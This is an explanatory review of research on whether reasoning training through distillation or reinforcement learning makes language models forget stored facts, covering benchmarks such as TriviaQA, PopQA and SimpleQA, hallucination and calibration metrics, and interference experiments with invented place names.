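# What factual knowledge language models lose, and keep, when they are trained to reason

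## Stored facts, reasoning training and how loss is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts each next token well. The network learns facts as well as grammar this way, so it can name the capital of Australia without looking it up. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, many developers have added reasoning training, a later stage that teaches the model to work through problems in long written steps before it answers. This has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but it also changes the weights that store facts, and reports conflict on how factual accuracy is affected. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues,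 2025) starts from two such reports. DeepSeek reported better factual accuracy in its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI found more false answers in its o3 model than in the older o1.

### Facts in the weights

Parametric knowledge is the set of facts a model can give from its weights alone, without search or documents ("parameter" is another word for weight). *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) writes each such fact as a triple of subject, relationship and object, for instance (Zijah Sokolović, place of birth, Sarajevo). Pretraining leaves the model with a tendency to continue certain strings of words with "Sarajevo", rather than an explicit record of the triple. This tendency is usually stronger the more often the man and the city appeared together in the training text.

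A long-tail fact is one that appears rarely in the training text, such as the birthplace of a minor official. Models store these less reliably than common facts, and there is fairly good evidence that their rarity is the cause. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many pretraining documents mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and above 55% when there were about ten thousand. The rare questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators given the relevant text did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every matching document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a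 4.8-billion-weight model from scratch on the rest. On questions that originally had many matching documents, it did much worse than an otherwise identical model trained on the full corpus. On questions with few, the two models differed little, because the model trained on the full corpus also did badly.

Larger models of that time still did poorly on little-known subjects. Mallen and colleagues tested models on the 4,000 questions in their collection about the least-known subjects. A model with 20 billion weights answered 16% correctly, and davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-3, answered 19% correctly.

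Newer models show a different pattern. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from recalling it. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one it learned from, which the paper tests with a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the answer. A model recalls a fact if it gives it in reply to an ordinary question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with rare facts only a few points behind popular ones. In recall, that gap often exceeded 25 points.

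The test for whether a fact is encoded is easier to pass than the test for whether it is known. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two passage tasks, but as known only if the model gets mostly right answers to each of four questions, two of which run in reverse, from the object to the subject. Developers are also more likely to train on Wikipedia than on almost any other text, so a fact from an obscure local register may not be in the weights at all. Still, models seem to store many rare facts that they have trouble recalling. Facts that a model can barely recall are presumably the first it loses when later training disturbs the weights, though this is a guess until someone measures the same model before and after that training.

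### Three recipes for a reasoning model

Yao and colleagues sort reasoning models by how their developers made them. The cheapest method is distillation alone, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT trains a model to imitate example responses by raising the probability of each token in them. In distillation, another model, usually a stronger one, writes the examples. That model is called the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. The examples contain reasoning traces, the written steps that come before an answer. The student learns to match the wording of the trace as well as the final answer, without an explicit reward. DeepSeek made its small "R1-Distill" models this way, starting from the open Qwen and Llama models.

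Reinforcement learning alone works without a teacher's examples. The usual form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR): the model makes its own attempts at a problem, and a checker rewards those whose final answer is correct. The training text is thus on-policy data, meaning that the model in training generated it. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, spell out a common version. For each problem the model writes a group of $K$ attempts, in their case eight, and each attempt receives an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average:

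$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} r_j$$

If two of eight attempts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of +0.75, and each failed one has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The reward depends only on the final answer, not on the trace.

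Training for flagship models such as DeepSeek-R1 combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. A first round of SFT on long reasoning traces (the "cold start") trains the model to write them, and reinforcement learning then rewards traces that end in correct answers.

In all three cases the training problems are mostly mathematics, logic and code, since a program can check the answers. Neither objective tests unrelated facts such as the birthplace of a minor official, so if an update improves the model's algebra but weakens the link between Sokolović and Sarajevo, the weaker link does not lower the score. Many reinforcement-learning set-ups penalise KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution over outputs differs from another, and this is the closest thing to a safeguard. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point on the training problems,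 but it protects facts that never come up there only indirectly.

RLVR does not require this choice of data. Ma and Hewitt instead rewarded answers to trivia questions. A response scored 1 if it exactly matched the reference answer, 0.5 if it contained the reference answer, and 0 otherwise, with 0.1 subtracted for the wrong format. Under this rule too, a false answer and an admission of ignorance both score 0, so the reward does not encourage the model to admit ignorance.

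### The fact tests

Four question sets recur in this literature, all used as closed-book tests, where the model gets only the question.

TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 questions with answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, such as who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed* (Jack Higgins). Joshi and colleagues designed it as a reading test with documents attached, but later researchers left the documents out. Natural Questions (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) consists of real queries that people typed into Google, such as what colour John Wilkes Booth's hair was (jet-black). Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that it is often unclear which answers to accept for these queries.

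Both tests are old and lean towards well-known subjects. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that TriviaQA mostly draws on facts that appear between 100 and 100,000 times in the pretraining text. Ma and Hewitt report that GPT-5.2 already answers 90.8% of its questions correctly. A model could therefore lose many of the facts that appear only rarely in its pretraining text and keep its TriviaQA score.

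Mallen and colleagues built PopQA to test models on little-known facts. It has about 14,000 questions, made by putting Wikidata entries into 16 fixed templates, such as "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" It measures each subject's popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views, so that accuracy can be plotted against popularity. Answers to some templates are easy to guess. A model can often infer nationality from a person's name, and it will do passably on questions about colour by always answering "red". Questions about authors or directors are better evidence of what a model knows.

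SimpleQA is hard because its makers excluded easy questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had human trainers at OpenAI write questions with one indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The writer then saw four answers from OpenAI models, nearly always versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. A second trainer also had to reach the same answer independently. This left 4,326 questions, mostly on obscure matters. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of them correctly, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 8.6%.

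The questions were selected because some model failed them, so the scores don't estimate how many facts in the world a model knows. Small models also score close to zero. Yao and colleagues report 5.1% for the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, or roughly 220 correct answers, so training could lower its score by only about five points, however much knowledge it destroyed.

SimpleQA also has ordinary defects. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities and some wrong reference answers. They cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and favouring questions that three leading models had all missed. Several later studies use this shorter version.

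### Right, wrong and declined

Accuracy is the share of all questions a model answers correctly. It counts false answers and abstentions alike as failures. A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer, either because it does not know or because the question has none. Models differ widely in how often they abstain. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on short questions drawn from Wikipedia, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 declined to answer 83% of them, while GPT-4o declined 4%.

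A model's hallucination rate, how often it gives a false answer, depends on which questions are counted. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, gets 500 right and 300 wrong, and declines to answer 200. Its accuracy is 50%, and it gives false answers to 30% of all questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the false answers by the questions the model did not get fully right, which gives 300 out of 500, or 60%. Bang and colleagues divide by the questions the model attempted, which gives 300 out of 800, or 37.5%.

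A second model has exactly as much factual knowledge but never declines to answer, so it guesses on the 200 questions the first model declined. If every guess is wrong, it gets 500 right and 500 wrong. If one guess in ten is right by chance, it gets 520 right.

| | Declines 200 | Never declines, all guesses miss | Never declines, 20 guesses hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 500 | 520 |
| Wrong | 300 | 500 | 480 |
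| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 30% | 50% | 48% |
| Wrong, of those not right | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong, of those attempted | 37.5% | 50% | 48% |

A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer scores at least as high on accuracy as one that declines. A training stage that only made a model less willing to decline could therefore raise its accuracy slightly and its false answers a great deal, without adding or removing any facts in its weights. On the 60% measure, a model that never declines scores 100% (leaving aside partly correct answers) even if it gets 95% of the questions right. The measure covers only what a model does when it lacks the answer, so it is a poor guide to how often users will meet a falsehood. In late 2025 Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had 39% accuracy, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, which means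 they answered about 39% and 49% of all questions falsely.

Bang and colleagues object to calling every false answer a hallucination. They use the term only for output that departs from the model's training data or from the text it was given, so a model that faithfully repeats outdated training text makes an error but does not hallucinate. Yao and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues count any false answer as a hallucination, and the rates above are calculated the same way.

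To decline at the right moments, a model needs some estimate of how reliable its answers are. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 75% confidence, 75% should be correct. Wei and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model to state a percentage, and also by asking it the same question 100 times and taking the share of its most frequent answer. The two measures may differ because the model generates the stated percentage in the same way as any other text.

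Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the result into one number. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose the first model above gave 400 of its 800 answers with 90% confidence and got 320 of them right (80%). It gave the other 400 with 60% confidence and got 180 right (45%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 15 points, and the groups are equal in size, so the ECE is 0.125. A lower ECE is better, but a low ECE does not prove that a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model had given all 800 answers with 62.5% confidence, which is its average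 accuracy, the ECE would be zero, but the confidence would be useless for deciding when to decline to answer.

### Two comparisons that look alike

Many current models can answer with or without a reasoning trace. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked such hybrid models the same factual questions with thinking on and off. Both conditions use the same weights, and therefore the same stored facts, so any difference must come from how the model uses those facts. To test the limits of recall, they measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, with k up to 100. Thinking raised pass@k for every model they tested, on both question sets.

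That finding concerns how a trace affects the model's answers. Only a comparison of the model before and after reasoning training can show what the training changed, and confusing the two effects can get even the direction wrong. For example, a model might answer 50% of a set of rare questions correctly before reasoning training, then 40% with thinking off and 46% with thinking on afterwards. Turning thinking on raises the trained model's score by six points, but that score is still four points below the original model's. The thinking-off mode can't substitute for the original model because it uses the weights that training has already changed. That mode may also have received too little training, a possibility Gekhman and colleagues raise and try to control for.

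Published tables mix the effect of training with the effect of turning thinking on. Yao and colleagues list four models that went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, each with an improvement on SimpleQA. For Qwen3-32B, the rise from 5.8% to 6.7% compares the same model with thinking off and on. For GLM-4-32B, the rise from 8.4% to 9.0% compares a pretrained model with the reasoning model its developers made from it. Only the GLM figure is evidence of what training did, and it amounts to about 26 questions out of 4,326. DeepSeek-R1 is compared with DeepSeek-V3, which had its own post-training, because the pretrained model they share was too expensive to run.

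Ma and Hewitt's study includes a clear example of each comparison. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 45.2% on TriviaQA when they forced it to skip its reasoning and 60.1% when they let it reason. After they trained it on trivia questions, it scored 70.0%. The first gain shows the effect of reasoning before answering, and the second shows the effect of rewarding correct facts. Neither shows how GPT-OSS's original reasoning training affected its knowledge, because the model had already been through that training when the study began.

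Even a proper before-and-after comparison can miss losses if it reports only totals, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. Item-level forgetting measures only the losses, as the share of questions a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it.

### Four views

Researchers interpret the evidence in four ways, which are not mutually exclusive. One view is that reasoning training overwrites facts stored during pretraining. Another is that the facts stay encoded but the model no longer produces them when asked, so the loss is a failure of access. A third, supported by Gekhman and colleagues' results, is that reasoning improves recall on balance by helping the model retrieve facts it otherwise could not. The fourth is that the model retains about as much factual knowledge as before, and the real loss is in calibration and abstention, because it has become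 worse at recognizing when it lacks an answer.

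## The view that reasoning training overwrites stored facts

The weights that store a model's facts are also used in other computations, so training the model to reason may damage facts unrelated to the training problems. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have long known it from networks that learn one task after another. The two main reasons to think it happens in reasoning training are that some models score much lower on fact tests afterwards, and that experiments have shown how learning new facts can damage old ones. The argument is weakest in linking the lower scores to this kind of damage.

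### Falls on the fact tests

Yao and colleagues compared already released reasoning models with the models they started from, where they could get those. They asked both the same closed-book questions, 17,944 from TriviaQA and all of SimpleQA. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers, because exact matching would have marked "Brunei" wrong where the reference answer was "Abode of Peace". The models that had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved slightly, while the eight that had gone through only one mostly got worse.

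| Training | Starting model | TriviaQA, before → after (%) | SimpleQA, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B | 45.4 → 15.5 | 4.9 → 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.5 → 34.4 | 5.3 → 5.9 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.1 → 58.5 | 9.7 → 5.9 |
| Distillation alone | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 → 47.2 | 7.2 → 3.9 |
| Distillation alone | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.3 → 58.6 | 5.1 → 5.2 |
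| Distillation alone | Qwen3-14B | 60.6 → 62.3 | 7.8 → 5.2 |
| Distillation alone | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.1 → 63.0 | 9.7 → 7.4 |
| Distillation alone | Llama-3.3-70B | 74.1 → 75.2 | 21.9 → 16.9 |

The three smallest models lost between 16 and 30 points on TriviaQA, while none of the others lost more than six. Llama-3.3-70B is perhaps the best evidence for overwriting. It gained a point on TriviaQA, where most questions concern well-known subjects, but lost five on SimpleQA, where most concern obscure ones. Those five points were nearly a quarter of its previous SimpleQA score. Qwen3-14B shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The pattern is roughly what one would expect if training overwrites weakly stored facts first.

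### Other reasons for a lower score

Most of the starting models were base models, which continue a text and have not been trained to answer users. Yao and colleagues showed them three worked examples, so that a short answer was the natural continuation. The reasoning models saw the same examples inside the user's message but wrote a long trace before answering. The "before" and "after" scores therefore reflect a change in how the model answers as well as a change in its weights. Gekhman and colleagues found that a trace often helps recall, in which case the comparison would understate the loss. But a trace can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with stored facts.

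Yao and colleagues describe two such failures. In "flaw repetition", the model keeps repeating the same faulty reasoning. When asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero, the reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-7B, repeated one invented quotation until it had no room left for an answer. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer contradicts the trace. A distilled Qwen model concluded in its trace, without much confidence, that Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, but then gave Fred Hager as its answer.

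These failures may explain some, but not all, of DeepMath-Zero's 20-point fall on TriviaQA. The judge model found repetition in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and a mismatch in 4.3%. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of all questions wrong, so the two failures together affected at most about 12% of all questions. Even if it would otherwise have answered all of those correctly, which is unlikely, about eight points of the fall would still need another explanation. Yao and colleagues give no such counts for MiMo-7B, which fell furthest.

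*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes similar behaviour in student models whose distillation had gone wrong. It covers questions that a student answered correctly by majority vote before distillation but failed afterwards. Some students reached the right intermediate answer, began to recheck it and switched to a wrong one. On knowledge questions, the usual failure was a confident false answer, and pass@16 was often much higher than majority-vote accuracy over 16 answers. The right answer still appeared among the samples but was no longer the most common. Some of these correct samples may be luck, but a fact that appears repeatedly is probably still in the weights.

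Yao and colleagues measured the average absolute change per weight in four models and found no tendency for models that changed more to lose more knowledge. GLM-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training, changed most and improved slightly on both tests. DeepMath-Zero changed least, by about one 290th as much, and lost 20 points on TriviaQA. They suggest in their conclusion that too little change may cause the errors, but four models of different sizes and families can hardly establish that. The result counts against the simplest version of the overwriting view, in which the loss depends only on how much the weights change. Other versions remain possible, because an average over billions of weights cannot show which facts a change affected. A small change to sensitive weights could do more harm than a large change elsewhere.

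The main limit of this evidence is that Yao and colleagues did not train the models themselves. The models' developers chose the data, the length of training and the starting point, and any of these could account for part of the differences between models.

### False statements inside the trace

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also worked with released models, comparing six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models. For example, they compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the R1-Distill models with Qwen and Llama models of the same size. The reasoning models had much higher hallucination rates on all three tests. For TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese, the rate is the share of answers that a grader model judged untruthful. For HaluEval, it is how often the model chose the wrong one of two candidate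 answers to a question.

None of these tests requires a model to recall a rare fact, and HaluEval even includes the right answer in the prompt. A model would do worse on HaluEval if it had lost the relevant fact, but also if it still had the fact and reasoned its way to a wrong answer. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and attributed most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. This finding fits faulty reasoning at least as well as it fits lost knowledge.

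They blame the reward. Suppose an attempt earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model succeeds with probability $p$. A failed attempt then produces no update and a successful one produces some update $v$. The average update is $pv$ and its variance is $p(1-p)\lVert v\rVert^2$. Relative to the square of the average, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\lVert v\rVert^2}{p^2\lVert v\rVert^2}=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

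This equals 1 when the model succeeds half the time and 99 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, so on hard problems most attempts produce no learning and an occasional success produces a large update. Li and Ng add that a model must keep its outputs varied to find a right answer by chance, and that this variety makes false statements more likely. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer always earns 0, so it gets no training signal to change.

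These arguments may explain why a model becomes erratic or stays wrong, but they don't involve damage to stored facts. They also cannot apply to four of the six models, because DeepSeek trained those four by imitation, without reward.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful study of distillation, in medicine. The researchers did the training themselves, so they know exactly what training separates the original model from the distilled one. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate solutions generated by DeepSeek-V3.2, two for each of 10,178 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On 1,273 test questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy, by majority vote over 64 answers per question, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%.

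The student's reasoning became less reliable after distillation. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each step of a trace in isolation, with instructions to mark only factual errors and ignore tone and confidence. Excluding the steps it was unsure of, it found errors in 30.6% of steps before distillation and 50.3% after. The average rise per question was 16.1 points. The teacher's own traces had errors in 17.3% of steps. In one example, both versions of the student chose the right option, but the distilled one confused a kidney's impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

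The rise seems to be real. Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found a gap of about 13 points. Even when both versions of the student gave the right final answer, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Part of the effect came from 870 training traces that the teacher wrote after seeing the correct option, but about three quarters of the gap remained when Jiang and colleagues retrained the student without them.

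It is less clear that the student forgot any medicine. It might instead have learned to write like a specialist, and so to make specific claims that it never had the knowledge to get right. Jiang and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and several of their results support it:

- On MedMCQA, a different medical exam, the student's accuracy barely moved (59.6% to 59.4%), while errors in its steps rose from 32.2% to 49.5%. Large losses of medical knowledge should have lowered the accuracy too, although four-option questions are forgiving.
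- The steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis got worst, going from 31.1% to 61.8% wrong. These are the steps where imitating a specialist demands the most knowledge.
- With a weaker teacher, the student's error rate rose only to 41.1%.
- Mistral-7B, a much weaker student, made fewer errors after distillation (49.1% of steps, down from 56.5%).

The gain in accuracy didn't require new medical knowledge either. Distillation turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones, and in 123 of those cases the right option had already been the student's second choice. The audit did not test whether the student had forgotten anything, which would require asking a plain question about each fact behind the false steps, before and after training.

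### How new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ran that kind of before-and-after check on simple facts, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is written in. They sorted the facts by how well a model knew them, asking each question 20 times, each time preceded by different worked examples. Facts the model always got right counted as well known, and facts it never got right counted as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on well-known facts left out of the training.

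In the first pass or two through the data, the model (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights) learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As the model then learned the unknown facts, accuracy on the held-out facts fell to 78%. In a control run with only well-known facts in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%. This is good evidence that learning new facts caused the fall, since the control run used the same format and method. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, ended at 85 to 86%, compared with 95 to 97% in their control runs.

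Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less securely. On facts answered correctly under some prompts but not others, the small model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%, and the larger models lost 18 to 19 percentage points. Long-tail facts are likely to be in this group, so a test of well-known facts probably understates the loss on long-tail ones.

The results were different for the least secure facts, which the model never gave as its first choice. Its accuracy on these was about 15 to 17% before the training. It stayed near 14% when the training included unknown facts and fell to 4 or 5% when it did not. The overwriting view has difficulty explaining that fall, because the training contained no unknown facts that could have caused it. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on secure facts trained the model to retrieve facts in a way that doesn't work for the least secure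 ones. If so, those facts may still have been in the weights.

The effect was also much smaller with ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses that mention facts only in passing. The model's accuracy on 229 well-known facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9%, then fell to 79.5%. The final accuracy was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the starting level.

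### A test with invented places

There are three main explanations for why learning a new fact should cost the model an old one.

According to the behavioural explanation, fine-tuning trains the model to answer without relying on its stored facts, because it rewards a definite answer to every training question, including those the model has no stored facts to answer. In that case, training on any unknown facts should cause losses, whatever the facts are about. If the cause is limited capacity, new facts displace old ones, and the losses should be spread widely and grow with the number of new facts. The remaining possibility is interference. The model represents similar things in similar ways, so changing one representation also affects others like it, and the losses should be concentrated among facts that resemble the new ones.

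Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions by teaching the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The countries were real, and the training was otherwise the same. The number of invented places ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case.

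Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by 0 to 4 points with identifiers at every scale. The results changed little when Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries used as answers with invented ones or random labels. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with identifiers.

They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place name with pieces of an identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. Then they taught the model 10,000 places of each kind.

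| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more an invented name resembled a real city to the untrained model, the worse the model did on real cities after training. This is strong evidence that similarity matters, but somewhat weaker evidence against a habit of answering, because habits can depend on context. Each invented place was assigned a random country, so a name that sounded Italian was as likely to be placed in Greece as in Italy. A model could learn from this to disregard what it associates with place names, and it would then do worse on Milan even if the stored fact were intact. A model trained on identifiers would not learn this.

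### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has a list of its own, $u_y$. The memory is a single matrix that adds up one product for every stored fact, where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$:

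$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top$$

To answer a question about $x$, the network computes a score for each candidate and gives the one with the highest score:

$$s_y(x)=u_y^\top W k_x=\sum_{x'}\,(u_y\cdot u_{f(x')})\,(k_{x'}\cdot k_x)$$

The sum on the right includes every stored fact, each weighted in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the key in the question. If all keys were at right angles to each other, the overlaps between different keys would be zero, and only Milan's own entry would affect the answer about Milan. Real keys overlap, so each entry slightly affects the answers about the others.

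Fine-tuning on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, adds one more product to the matrix:

$$\Delta W=\eta\,(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answers the model would have given before, weighted by their probabilities. The update therefore moves the model towards the new answer and away from its earlier guesses. For an old subject $x_h$, it changes the score of answer $y$ by

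$$\Delta s_y(x_h)=\eta\,u_y\cdot(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\;\times\;(k_{x_j}\cdot k_{x_h})$$

The first part depends only on the answers and is the same for every old subject. The second part is the overlap between the new key and the old one, and it determines which old facts feel the change. Suppose that for Milan the score of Italy is 0.4 above that of Greece, and that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece by 0.6 for Bergadena itself. If the two keys overlap by 0.7, the score of Greece rises by 0.42 for Milan as well, and the model now places Milan in Greece. An identifier whose key overlaps with Milan's by 0.1 would add only 0.06, and Milan would stay in Italy. (These numbers are made up.)

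When the model learns many new facts, some push Milan towards Greece and others towards Peru or Japan. Most of the effect is then a random fluctuation, and its size depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, $S_h$. Kaplan and colleagues arrive at an approximate rule, in which the model is less likely to forget a fact the larger this ratio is:

$$\frac{m_h\sqrt{d}}{\eta\sqrt{S_h}},\qquad S_h=\sum_j (k_{x_j}\cdot k_{x_h})^2$$

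The margin $m_h$ is how far the right answer was ahead of the closest alternative before training, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. Facts with small margins are the easiest to lose, which fits the heavier losses among less secure facts. Models with more dimensions should forget less, and the larger models did.

The rule also gives a reason to be cautious in interpreting Yao and colleagues' analysis of weight changes. Learning about Bergadena and learning about an identifier can change the weights by the same amount but do very different damage to the model's knowledge of Milan, because the damage depends on the overlap with Milan, which the size of the change doesn't measure.

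The model has problems as a quantitative theory, though. The derivation assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the representations of real places drifted, and drifted further when the new names were similar. It also assumes that no two new facts share an answer, which is false in an experiment with a million places and only a couple of hundred countries. Putting the measured similarities straight into the rule also gives the wrong prediction. A million identifiers with an overlap of 0.45 give an $S_h$ of about 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places cannot give more than 10,000. The identifiers should then cause far more forgetting, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Perhaps all the representations share a large common component that inflates the measured similarity without causing interference.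 The account is best treated as qualitative, which is how Kaplan and colleagues describe it.

### Whether the model runs out of room

Kaplan and colleagues argue that limited capacity would have produced similar losses for names and identifiers, since the number of new facts was the same. That seems right for their experiment, but a rough calculation shows that the new facts needed little of the model's capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on random data, which can only be memorised. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of published estimates of 2 to 4 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 1.5 billion weights could hold about 5.4 billion bits. Picking one of 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million invented places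 would need less than 8 million bits, or about 0.15% of the total. Even if the model had been full, storing them would have displaced too little to notice.

Capacity could still matter in heavier training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) makes the best case for this. Pretraining a model to a given quality with the least compute takes roughly 7 to 20 tokens of text per weight. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run use far more text, up to 60,000 tokens per weight, and such a model may have little room left for new information. In experiments on English and Spanish web text, models close to saturation could not absorb new information without forgetting some of the old. Among models with the same pretraining loss (meaning they predicted text equally well), larger ones forgot less.

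This fits the drops in TriviaQA scores, which were largest in the smallest models. It also fits the medical audit, where errors per question rose by an average of 16.1 points for the student with 8 billion parameters, compared with only 3.9 and 5.2 points for the students with 14 and 32 billion. But interference also predicts that larger models forget less, and a larger student may know more medicine to begin with, so we can't tell from size alone which explanation is right.

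The capacity argument is more plausible for distillation than for reinforcement learning. Hundreds of thousands of long distillation traces contain billions of tokens, although it is unclear how much new information the student retains from them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, and a reward of 1 or 0 provides at most one bit of information per attempt.

### From taught facts to reasoning traces

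The models in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments were not reasoning models, and they learned short facts rather than long reasoning traces. Applying the result to reasoning training requires assuming that the traces contain facts the student doesn't know, that the student stores those facts as it learns to reason, and that the new facts resemble the ones it might lose.

A strong teacher's traces probably contain facts unfamiliar to the student, especially in medicine or science, but it is more doubtful that the student stores them. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, collected 48,000 solutions to mathematics problems and trained one set of students on those with correct final answers and another on those with wrong ones. The students trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones. They also got better at the problems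 whose wrong solutions they had studied, which would be strange if they had been memorising the content. In another experiment, students trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight improved about as much as students trained on a random selection.

Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mostly teaches a way of working and requires little new knowledge. If they are right, a student model could learn to reason without taking in many new facts, so there would be less to interfere with the old ones. But they measured only what students gained, not what they forgot. Students might still learn facts that don't improve their scores, and those facts could interfere with what they already knew.

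The biggest problem for the overwriting view is its assumption that interference depends on similarity, which doesn't explain why DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Solutions to algebra problems mention few towns, novelists or minor officials, so training on them should leave most trivia intact. DeepMath-Zero also had no teacher to supply unfamiliar facts, so the mechanism that Kaplan and colleagues found probably didn't cause the loss. That mechanism better fits distillation on medical or scientific traces, where new and old facts have similar subjects.

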